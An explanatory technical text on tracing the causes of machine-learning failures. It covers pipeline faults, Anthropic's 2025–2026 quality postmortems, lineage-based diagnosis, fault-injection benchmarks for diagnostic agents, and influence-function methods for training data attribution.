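Faults can also hide each other. Suppose one bug loses half of all listening events and another records every remaining event twice. Average listening looks normal, but if a team repairs either bug alone, the average becomes wrong and the team will naturally blame the repair.

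### The search crosses team boundaries

At the streaming service, one team might run the source tables, another the model and a third the discounts. Underwood (2021) notes in *ML Outage Fable* that companies use machine learning for important work, so these systems tend to span the whole organisation. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, almost as many as reported trouble with root causes.

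In five of the seven focus groups, participants told Leest and colleagues that they lacked a systematic overview of how their data and models depended on each other. One of these groups described a configuration change in the intake of source data that passed through several stages before it appeared as a rise in false alarms. Tracing it took "a pretty busy two weeks". The group recorded every version of its configuration but did not automatically compare the dates of new versions with the dates of sudden changes in the data. By contrast, a team that had a graph of its data flow almost immediately found the filter that was reducing its sample.

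The people who maintain a model may not know about every system that depends on it. Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumer* for a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. Suppose the marketing team copies churn scores from a log and uses them to set the size of each discount. If the churn team retrains its model and the scores rise, discounts will grow, and the churn team won't know that its change was the cause.

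Other information exists only in people's memories. Sculley and colleagues give examples such as a feature that the system logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September and another with no data before 7 October. Someone who doesn't know these dates could easily mistake either problem for drift. Participants in one focus group said their monitoring tool was their colleagues, who reported any output that looked strange.

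Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) described whole teams working manually to keep models running, with on-call rotations and hand-written rules. The researchers had expected that teams could automate much of the work after deployment.

### What a search costs

Suppose a pipeline has 30 stages, all of which have changed since it last worked, and one of the changes is causing a failure. An engineer with a copy of the old pipeline can restore the first 15 stages. If the failure disappears, the fault is in those 15, and otherwise it is in the rest. Each check cuts the number of stages that could be at fault by about half, from 30 to 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so five checks are enough. If the failure is a crash that happens every time, the search might take an afternoon.

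It takes much longer if the failure is a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94%. By the earlier sample-size formula, each check has to compare two samples of about 8,150 outputs, so the search needs

5 checks × 2 samples × 8,150 = 81,500 labelled outputs

Even then, the search will often go wrong. With 80% power, a check misses a real fall one time in five, and one miss sends the search into the wrong half of the pipeline. In the worst case, the fall is present in all five checks, and the chance of detecting it every time is 0.8⁵, or 33%. On average, the search succeeds about 55% of the time, because in some checks the engineer has restored the faulty stage and there is no fall to miss. To raise the worst-case chance to 80%, the engineer needs about 14,000 outputs in each sample, or 140,000 in all.

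The work needed to get those labels depends on the system. The churn service can often reuse old labels, because whether a past subscriber left or stayed doesn't depend on which version of the pipeline scores her. If the service has kept the original data, it can also score the same subscribers with both versions, which reduces the number of labels needed. A chatbot writes new answers in every check, and each needs its own grade. At one minute per answer, grading 81,500 answers would take one person about 1,360 hours, or 34 weeks of full-time work.

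A fault that occurs only on live servers takes even longer to find. At 1,000 churn scores a day, collecting the two samples for each check takes about 16 days, and the outcomes take another 37 days to arrive. Five checks in a row would take almost nine months, and the pipeline would keep changing during that time.

Halving also assumes a single fault that behaves the same way every time. Suppose the engineer instead tests each new stage separately in a healthy copy of the pipeline. Two changes that do harm only in combination would each pass. Thirty stages make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, and testing all of them at 16,300 outputs per pair would take about 7.1 million outputs. About 11 harmless pairs would also show a significant fall by chance.

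Restoring old stages works better when a failure needs two faults together, because restoring either stage removes the failure. It works badly when each fault can cause the whole failure on its own, because removing only one changes nothing and both look harmless.

If the fault is in the training data, the engineer may have to train a new model for every check. The large image network in Wang and Feizi's experiment took 5.3 hours to train, so five checks would take more than a day. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different models, so each check may need several runs to separate the effect of the data from chance. Few organisations could afford to repeat the original training of a large language model even once to test a suspicion.

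### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems entirely to bugs in the systems that run the models, not to data drift. The account is the company's own, but it is unusually detailed.

| Bug | Start | Models affected | Effect on answers | End |
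|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Lower quality | Fix released on 4 September, in place on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| A faulty setting corrupted token choice | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
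| A compiler bug removed likely tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which happened to send more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests.

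About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in this period had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests that were misrouted could be much smaller, because each person makes many requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a user who sends 45 independently routed requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had a bad experience throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing. This would mislead an engineer trying to reproduce the bug. If each request were routed independently, the engineer would need about 373 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. With sticky routing, an engineer who started on a healthy server could send far more requests in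 the same conversation and never see the fault.

The model normally chooses each token at random from the likely ones, but the compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Some of Anthropic's servers use Google's TPU chips, and a *compiler* translates the model's program into instructions for them. The model calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers to run them faster. Parts of the program therefore produced different results for which token was the most probable.

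Engineers had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, this one in *approximate top-k*, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For certain model settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on.

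### Why tests and complaints did not separate the bugs

Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers check some answers by hand, and deployed new versions first to a *canary*, a trial in which a new version serves a small share of traffic before it replaces the old one. These checks did not reveal the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not change the final result of a test.

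Most accuracy tests would have missed the fault in any case, because it affected such a small share of requests. Suppose 95% of answers are normally good, and misrouting turns a tenth of the answers it affects from good to bad. When it affects 0.8% of requests, overall quality falls by 0.08 points, and detecting that takes about 1.2 million graded answers in each sample. When it affects 16%, quality falls by 1.6 points, and about 3,350 graded answers per sample are enough. The tests also have to run on the systems where the fault occurs. Anthropic has since decided to run its evaluations continuously on the live systems, partly to catch routing errors like this one.

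User complaints came from the affected systems, but they mixed together three bugs that produced different symptoms on different models and hardware. The early complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't see many of the examples they needed.

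The diagnosis changed during the investigation. On 9 September Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs and described the second as affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September the company added Opus 3 after noticing user complaints that matched the compiler bug. The postmortem on 17 September described three bugs and reported that engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. They rolled back the change there anyway as a precaution, which was reasonable, but nobody has established whether the bug ever affected that model.

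Anthropic also replaced approximate top-k with an exact calculation, which had become much more efficient since the company first chose the approximation. Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency and removed the known fault without waiting for a compiler repair.

### Another search in 2026

Similar problems occurred again in the spring of 2026, in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the underlying models or the servers that run those models.

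On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to shorten long waits. The company knew from its tests that this would make answers slightly worse. Users minded more than it had expected, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Complaints about usage limits and complaints about forgetfulness could therefore have had the same cause.

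The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had its models review the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, in code the company already knew was faulty, and it doesn't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

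The third change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The report doesn't include the size of the test or the normal variation in its score, so an outsider can't calculate how likely such a drop was by chance, although a drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation.

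The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and each of the three affected a different group of users. Together they looked like a general decline that came and went, much as the three bugs had the year before.

OpenAI has searched for a similar decline in Codex. Its *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a plan to move every employee to outside users' setup, review recent infrastructure changes, and run extra tests across its hardware combinations. Anthropic likewise decided after its 2026 investigation that more of its staff should use the exact public version of Claude Code. A company can't rely on its employees to notice the problems customers see if they use a different version.

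### The recorded cost of failures

The sources document how long the harm lasted much better than how much work was involved. Anthropic's routing bug ran for 30 days before the company released a fix, and the bug that deleted reasoning ran for 15. The filter in the focus groups went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's "over a week" and the focus group's two weeks are calendar time, and neither source reports how many people worked on the problem.

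The problems also affected users. Fortune (2026) reported that several Claude Code users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

None of these sources both gives a cost in money and shows how it was calculated. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the cost from the 2025 postmortem, because it gives the shares of requests that were affected but not the number of requests, the hours of work or the refunds.

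There is equally little evidence on how much time better tools would save, because only nine of the 78 tools reviewed by Naveed and colleagues have been tested in live production. The vendor Sentry says that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its software and resolve incidents 20–30% faster as a result. Naveed and colleagues cite this as an example of a claim without a formal evaluation.

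## Locating the faulty part of the pipeline

The engineer in the earlier search by halving started with 30 suspect stages. *Lineage*, a record of the sources and transformations that produced a piece of data, usually narrows the search to far fewer. It is often a graph that links each feature to the tables and code it came from.

### Walking back from a bad feature

A lineage graph is most useful when the pipeline also records a few facts at each step. The table gives examples for the churn model.

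| Step | What to record | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source table | Column names, types and row counts | Another team has renamed a column |
| Join | Whether each subscriber found a match | The join to the listening log fails |
| Aggregation | Age of the listening snapshot | The snapshot has not refreshed |
| Mapping | The payment code next to the resulting payment type | The same code now gives a different type |
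| Billing script | The version that processed each row | Only some servers run the new code |
| Imputation | Which values were missing before the software filled them | A default age has replaced real ages |
| Discount rule | The version of its settings | Someone has lowered the threshold |

Suppose risk scores jump on 1 March. An engineer with these records could trace the cause as follows:

1. Compare each feature with last month's values. Twelve have changed, and all of them describe listening.
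2. Follow the graph back from those twelve. They share four upstream stages: the listening log, its join to the member table, the daily summary, and the script that fills missing values.
3. Check the records for those stages. The log has its usual number of rows, but the share of subscribers without a match has risen from 1% to 50%.
4. Look for recent changes to the join or its inputs. On 28 February another team changed the format of subscriber identifiers.

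Even if nobody had recorded the failed matches, testing four stages by halving would take two checks instead of five.

Few of the teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups could have followed all these steps. Two of the seven groups had lineage graphs, generated automatically by dbt and Luigi, which run data transformations in order. Only one group recorded how fresh its feature tables were, and only one tracked versions of its decision rules. One group reduced false alarms by waiting for two signals to change together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of the model's predictions.

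The engineer also has to know how each component behaves when nothing is wrong. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examined 136 incidents that researchers had caused deliberately. The faulty component was among the suspects in 99% of the incident periods, but it showed the largest anomaly in only 8%, so an engineer who started with the largest anomaly would usually have investigated the wrong component. Two other components looked unusually slow in 97–98% of periods with no fault.

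Data lineage shows which features a fault can reach, but not how much the fault affects the model. It also doesn't help when the pipeline is working and the model fails because the world has changed.

### Population change or data fault?

Leest and colleagues list two more possible causes of the fall in page visits from younger shoppers in the earlier example. One is a competitor's sale, which may require retraining, and the other is a change in a table's format, which requires a repair.

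A pipeline fault and a real change in behaviour may produce the same recorded inputs. In the earlier example, the failed join raised the recorded number of light listeners from 260 to 630 out of 1,000. Nobody's behaviour had changed, so 100 subscribers would still leave. If 370 heavy listeners had really become light listeners and started leaving at the light listeners' rate, about 204 would leave.

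Importance weighting gives more weight to the kinds of reference row that have become more common. It assumes that the population has changed, so it would estimate 204 in both cases. *Optimal transport* assumes that the population has stayed the same. It pairs each new row with a labelled reference row, keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible, and gives the new row that reference row's label. It would therefore estimate 100 in both cases.

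In their test on the KKBOX churn data, Leest and colleagues also measured the error caused by making the wrong assumption. They simulated the failed join by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the rows. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
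| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When both changes happened at once, a team would have done better to assume that performance hadn't changed.

### Replaying a fault on labelled data

The solution that Leest and colleagues propose is to reproduce both kinds of change on reference data, where the outcomes are known:

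1. Use the pipeline's records to find out how each known fault behaves now. For example, the join fails for 50% of subscribers.
2. Reproduce the fault in the reference data. Choose half of the rows at random, delete the fields that the join would have supplied, and fill them with the live pipeline's defaults.
3. Weight the reference rows to match the current mix of subscribers, using only data that the faults have not affected.
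4. Run the deployed model on these rows and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. This gives an estimate of its current performance.
5. Repeat the test with one fault left out, to estimate the effect of repairing it.

The *repair gain* is the difference between the last two results:

repair gain = performance with every current fault except this one − performance with every current fault

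Each type of fault needs a different replay. For a stale snapshot, the software replaces the listening totals in the reference data with older ones from the archive. For a lagging event stream, it removes the most recent events and recalculates the totals. For a changed payment mapping, it learns from current records how codes translate into payment types, then applies that translation to the reference codes. This works even if the team can't run the code that changed.

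The weighting in step 3 is harder when a fault affects an important feature. If every listening total is stale, the software can still weight by age and country, but those weights won't show whether people of the same age and country now listen less. A join that fails at random causes less trouble, because the subscribers who still have a match are representative of the rest.

The current population also affects how much a repair is worth. Suppose the service sends a discount to every recorded light listener, and the join fails for half of subscribers. In the reference month, 370 heavy listeners would get a discount by mistake. Repairing the join would avoid sending discounts to 360 people who were going to stay, but also to 10 who were about to leave. If only 370 of the 1,000 subscribers are now heavy listeners and the join still fails for half, about 185 get a discount by mistake, and the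 repair saves about 180 discounts, half as many as before.

### How accurate the replays were

Leest and colleagues used the injected faults described earlier to test the method on the churn data, trip durations, loan defaults and 12 public datasets with controlled differences in population. The table shows the average errors for churn, in F1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. "Replay" means the full method, including the weighting.

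| Type of fault | Current F1, assuming no change | Current F1, importance weighting | Current F1, replay | Repair gain, assuming none | Repair gain, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Stale data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Inconsistent data | 11.3 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Replay gave the best estimate of current F1 in all three rows, but its errors of 7 to 8 points were several times larger than the average effect of the faults, so a team couldn't rely on it to detect a loss of 2 points.

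The estimates of repair gain were more useful. The fifth column shows the average error from assuming a repair has no effect, which equals the average size of the true effect. Replay's errors were about half to two-thirds as large, which is rough but can help a team decide which of two faults to repair first. These estimates are probably more accurate because both tests use the same reference rows, so some of the errors cancel.

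The benefit varied between datasets. For trip durations with inconsistent data, replay reduced the error in R² from 0.70 to 0.05. For the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than replay.

The twelve-week churn simulation described earlier shows how a team might use these estimates. In week 9, correcting the monetary units in the billing data would have helped far more than any other repair. Replay correctly identified that repair as the best one but underestimated the gain. When the replay results were not weighted for the current population, they suggested that the repair would do slight harm.

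Replay also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The observed churn rate had nearly doubled from the week before, and performance fell even without the injected faults. The cause is unknown. A change in P(Y|X) could explain the fall, and weighting by inputs can't reproduce such a change.

The main tests also assumed that the team had identified every fault. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became more accurate as the method received information about more of them. Even with information about only one fault, estimating the repair gain was better than assuming no gain. None of the tests covered a wrongly identified fault. The pipelines had few steps between source table and feature, and nobody has tried the method on a live service.

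### Dividing a loss among several changes

If outcomes are available from both periods, a team can estimate how much each changed distribution contributed to a loss of performance. Zhang and colleagues do this with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors.

In the earlier two-group example, where the churn model's error rose by 14 points, the contribution of each change depended on the order of the calculation. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

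| Order | Due to the mix | Due to the changed error |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 8 points | 6 points |
| Change the error first | 12 points | 2 points |
| Average | 10 points | 4 points |

With more than two changes, let V(S) be the rise in error if only the distributions in the set S had changed. The contribution of distribution d, out of n distributions in total, is

contribution of d = (1/n) Σ [V(S with d added) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

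The sum covers every set S that doesn't include d, |S| is the number of distributions in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In our example, the mix contributes ½(8 − 0) + ½(14 − 2) = 10 points.

The contributions always add up to the total change. A distribution that hasn't changed contributes zero, and one whose change improved the model's performance contributes a negative amount to the error. Most of the combinations never occurred, so Zhang and colleagues simulate them by weighting the labelled data from the first period.

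The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients in the Midwestern United States and tested it on patients in the South, with only 250 Southern records. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 higher in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of this difference (0.0108) to the patients' age. Adding older patients to the Midwestern training data reduced the gap by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the few Southern records. However, the researchers had created much of the age difference by removing older patients from the original training data, so the test shows that the method can find a planted cause, which is weaker evidence than finding an unknown one.

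Shapley attribution needs outcomes from both periods to estimate how P(Y|X) has changed. For churn, that means waiting 37 days.

It also needs a *causal graph*, a diagram that shows which variables directly influence which others. In the earlier example of label shift, the share who leave doubled, and light listeners became more common and more likely to leave. If the graph shows listening influencing leaving, the method divides the effect between P(X) and P(Y|X). If the graph shows the reverse, because people first decide to leave and then listen less, the method attributes the whole effect to P(Y). Data from the two periods generally can't show which graph is right, so someone has to know how the data arise. The method also assumes that the data include every variable in the graph.

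The amount of computation also grows quickly. With n distributions there are 2ⁿ combinations to evaluate, which is 4 for two distributions and 1,024 for ten. The churn model's 76 features and its outcome would make 77 distributions and about 1.5 × 10²³ combinations. A team could estimate the average from a random sample of orderings, or group the features by source table, which would leave only 16 combinations for three tables and the outcome.

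Even a good attribution doesn't distinguish a data fault from a population change, because the method uses recorded values, and a failed join can make those values look like concept drift. The team would still need the pipeline's own records to find the broken join.

### Searching for the group that fails

When a failure affects only some subscribers, the pattern can help identify the cause. If the model has become worse only for people who pay in yen, the currency conversion is an obvious place to look.

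In four of the seven focus groups, Leest and colleagues found teams that tracked results separately for segments such as countries or new customers. One team noticed that false positives had risen in some segments and false negatives in others. Every segment had changed, which suggested an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system.

Software can search for groups that nobody thought to track. One method is to mark each past prediction as right or wrong and train a small decision tree to predict the mistakes. Each branch then describes a group, such as annual subscribers under 25, and the team can look at the branches with the highest error rates. Zhang and colleagues point out that many such searches find where a model performs badly without examining what has changed in the data. A group found this way may have had a high error rate since the model was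 first used.

Searching through many groups also produces false leads. If the service divides each of its 76 features into four bands, there are 304 groups based on a single feature and 45,600 based on two. Testing all the two-feature groups at the 5% level would give about 2,280 false alarms if nothing was wrong. The team can avoid most of these by searching one half of the data for the worst groups and testing only those groups on the other half.

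Groups based on the pipeline's own records are especially useful. Suppose half the servers run a new billing script, and the service assigns subscribers to servers at random. Both groups of subscribers then come from the same population in the same week. If the model is clearly less accurate for one group, the script is a much more likely cause than a change in the world.

### Testing a diagnosis with planted faults

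A team may never be certain what caused a real incident, so researchers test a diagnostic method by deliberately damaging a healthy pipeline and checking whether the method finds the damage. Leest and colleagues also used this technique, called *fault injection*.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) presents a test of this kind for AI agents that investigate databases. In one case, a date error makes a table supply the previous day's exchange rates. The wrong rates pass into the payments table, then the revenue table, and finally a dashboard, which shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. No step reports an error. The agent sees only the wrong total and has to identify the exchange-rate table as the cause.

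The benchmark also records which tables and files the agent opened, because an agent that names the right table without looking may have guessed. An answer counts as supported if the agent inspected at least half of the objects on the path between the fault and the symptom.

Planted bugs don't always reduce performance. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert bugs into working machine learning projects, then used *ablation* (removing changes and measuring the effect) to identify which bugs reduced performance.

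One study used 22 projects to compare 14 models, which had to find and repair bugs without seeing the original code. The highest success rate was 95% at the easiest level, with one bug in each project, and 9% at the hardest, with about 50. A model with an independent 95% chance of repairing each bug would repair all 50 about 8% of the time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that each bug became harder to find.

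The main weakness of fault injection is that researchers choose the faults. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults don't occur in the same proportions as natural ones. A method could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail on the faults most common in a particular service.

### Agents that look for the cause

*DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) describes an agent-based tool that diagnoses problems in training data and models. It first runs up to 80 standard checks, 44 of them for tables of features. The checks cover missing and conflicting values, drift between training and test data, overlap between the two, badly calibrated scores, and groups for which the model performs poorly. Three language-model agents then interpret the data statistics, the check results and the saved model. A fourth agent combines their findings, looks up standard advice, ranks the likely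 causes and suggests repairs.

The published evidence for DeepFix comes mainly from one consulting project, in which a model estimated food waste from photographs. The tool found two serious faults: 75% of the labels in the test set never appeared in the training set, and the two sets of photographs differed greatly in brightness and colour. But Seydou and Sharma have only planned a larger study, and they report no figure for how often the tool's diagnoses are right. The tool also works from datasets and model files, so it could report that a feature has too many missing values but could not trace them to a broken join.

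*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that uses lineage to diagnose failures. Fixed rules handle familiar failures first. For the rest, the agent looks up similar past incidents, follows the lineage graph upstream from the failing table, and reads the logs from around the time of the failure. It must cite evidence for its conclusion, because a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not the evidence supports it.

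In one of the paper's invented examples, a churn model has become less accurate. The agent finds that a promotion has changed two behavioural features. Its memory contains a similar problem that retraining solved, so it recommends retraining again. Such advice needs checking, because a failed join can change the same features. The example also assumes that the service can measure current accuracy, but in the KKBOX version of the task that measurement would arrive 37 days late. Eshun and colleagues describe their design as "prescriptive, not empirical" and give no success rate.

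The best figures come from DataTrace, in which Kwok and colleagues tested seven commercial models available by early July 2026, with 128 attempts each. On average, the models named the right cause 48% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 68.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst, at 19.5%. On average, 18% of each model's correct answers lacked enough supporting evidence. If only supported answers count, GPT-5.6 Sol's score falls to 58.6%.

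The correct answers that lacked enough evidence all came from cases with an explicit error, not from silent faults. The error message often contained a clue. In one early set of tests, it revealed which column had been renamed, and GPT-5 always gave the right answer but usually inspected too little of the path.

Accuracy fell as the number of steps between the fault and the symptom grew, and was close to zero at five steps, although few cases had that many. The models were better at finding duplicate records and wrong join conditions than at finding planted missing values. Their weakness at finding missing values is worrying for a service whose joins fail silently. In a separate test, two older agent systems had access to a useful log of incident reports but never opened it.

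Agents that diagnose faults in other kinds of software have similar problems. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations of faults in microservices, which are systems of small cooperating programs. Agents that found the right component often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread. When agents failed, they had often investigated unaffected parts of the system or ignored decisive evidence they had already collected. A tool designed to catch these mistakes raised accuracy in all 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

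The 90% acceptance rate for Google's Auto-Diagnose is not comparable with the 48% in DataTrace, where the agent had to name the exact object at fault. In *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026), three experienced developers judged Auto-Diagnose's diagnoses of 71 real test failures and accepted 64. They accepted a diagnosis if any of the log lines it highlighted gave accurate context for the cause. The failures were also in ordinary software, where a test had already shown that something was wrong and left a log to read.

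An agent that is right half the time can still save work if the team tests its suggestion. Suppose the engineer first tests the stage that the agent names, and goes on to the five checks of the search by halving only if that stage is innocent. If the agent is right with probability a, and the checks are reliable, the expected number of checks is

1 + 5(1 − a)

This gives 3.6 checks at the average accuracy in DataTrace and 2.6 at the best accuracy. For a one-point fall in accuracy, where each check needs 16,300 labelled outputs, the average agent would reduce the total from 81,500 outputs to about 58,700. An agent that was right less than a fifth of the time would increase the total.

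## Tracing behaviour to training records

Every stage of a pipeline can work correctly and still produce a bad model if the fault is in the records. In the churn example, the 540 scripted accounts passed through every join and calculation without an error. A team that has seen a bad output wants to find the records whose removal before training would have changed it. Researchers call this problem *training data attribution*. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as a way to debug models trained on more data than people can check by hand.

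### Retraining without the suspects

The direct method is to remove the records, retrain the model and look at the new output. A team that suspects a group, such as all accounts that share a payment card, needs only one extra training run, or a few if results vary by chance. Without a suspected group, the number of runs grows quickly. The table assumes 1,000 training records and ten seconds per run.

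| What the team removes | Training runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Each record in turn | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Each pair | 499,500 | 58 days |
| Each group of ten | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 × 10¹⁶ years |
| Every possible subset | about 10³⁰¹ | about 3 × 10²⁹⁴ years |

For larger models, even the first row is impractical. The large image network mentioned earlier took 5.3 hours to train on 1.28 million images, so retraining it without each image in turn would take about 770 years on the same hardware. The results might also be unreliable. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the measured effect of removing one record is very sensitive to chance differences between training runs.

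### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the effect of removing a record without training again. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. If z is a training record and z′ is the output under investigation, the influence of z on z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the *gradient* of the loss on the training record. It has one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on z changes as that parameter increases.
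- H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves when the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one record into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat.
- ∇L(z′) is the gradient of the loss on the output. Multiplying by it converts the shift in the parameters into a change in that loss. (The ᵀ only means that the list of numbers is written as a row.)

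Dividing the result by the number of training records, n, estimates how much the loss on z′ would have risen if z had been absent. A large positive score means record z supported the output.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, the predicted share of light listeners who leave. The loss on each record is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a leaver and 0 for a stayer, so the gradient is θ − y and H is 1. In the reference month, 80 of 260 light listeners left, so θ is 30.8%. The estimated shift in θ from removing one leaver is (0.308 − 1)/260, or −0.27 percentage points. Exact retraining without that record gives θ = 79/259, which is also a fall of 0.27 points.

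The calculation becomes impractical for large models because H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up 4 million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting H by standard methods would take roughly 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual fixes make H invertible, but the score then no longer quite estimates the effect of removing a record and retraining.

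### Approximations for large models

Most practical methods first compress the gradients. *Gradient projection* multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which might reduce a billion numbers to 4,096. Two gradients that point in similar directions usually still do afterwards. A Hessian for the compressed gradients would have about 17 million entries, which is manageable.

The methods differ in how they treat curvature. Gradient similarity, the simplest, leaves it out and compares the two gradients directly. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a matrix that shows which parts of the compressed gradients tend to be large together. This gives less weight to directions that many training records share.

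K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries, while the two smaller matrices have 2 million in total. The approximation assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently, which is only roughly true.

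Other methods follow the course of training or retrain on random subsets of the training data, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes. *Data Shapley values* use retraining. They average over orders, as the Shapley values for changed distributions in the previous section do, but each contributor is a training record, and V(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the records in S. Even an estimate from a sample of orders needs many training runs, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls the computation infeasible for even moderately sized models.

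In a production pipeline, the record at fault may be in a source table. Suppose one wrong entry in the list of payment codes affects 300 training rows. Valuing each row separately would divide the error's effect among all 300, so the team can value the source records instead. For each subset of source records, it uses lineage to find which training rows would disappear or change, rebuilds the training data and evaluates the resulting model. The wrong entry then receives the whole effect as a single value. To reduce the computation, the team can replace the real model with one that predicts from the most similar past rows, which needs no training. The values then describe the substitute, which may depend on different records from the real model.

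### Tests on language models

An attribution method should predict what happens when someone changes the training data. In one standard test, the *linear datamodeling score*, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data. They add up the method's scores for the records in each subset, then check whether higher totals go with higher measured outputs. Researchers also test whether the method can find documents known to support an answer, and compare the method with ordinary text search.

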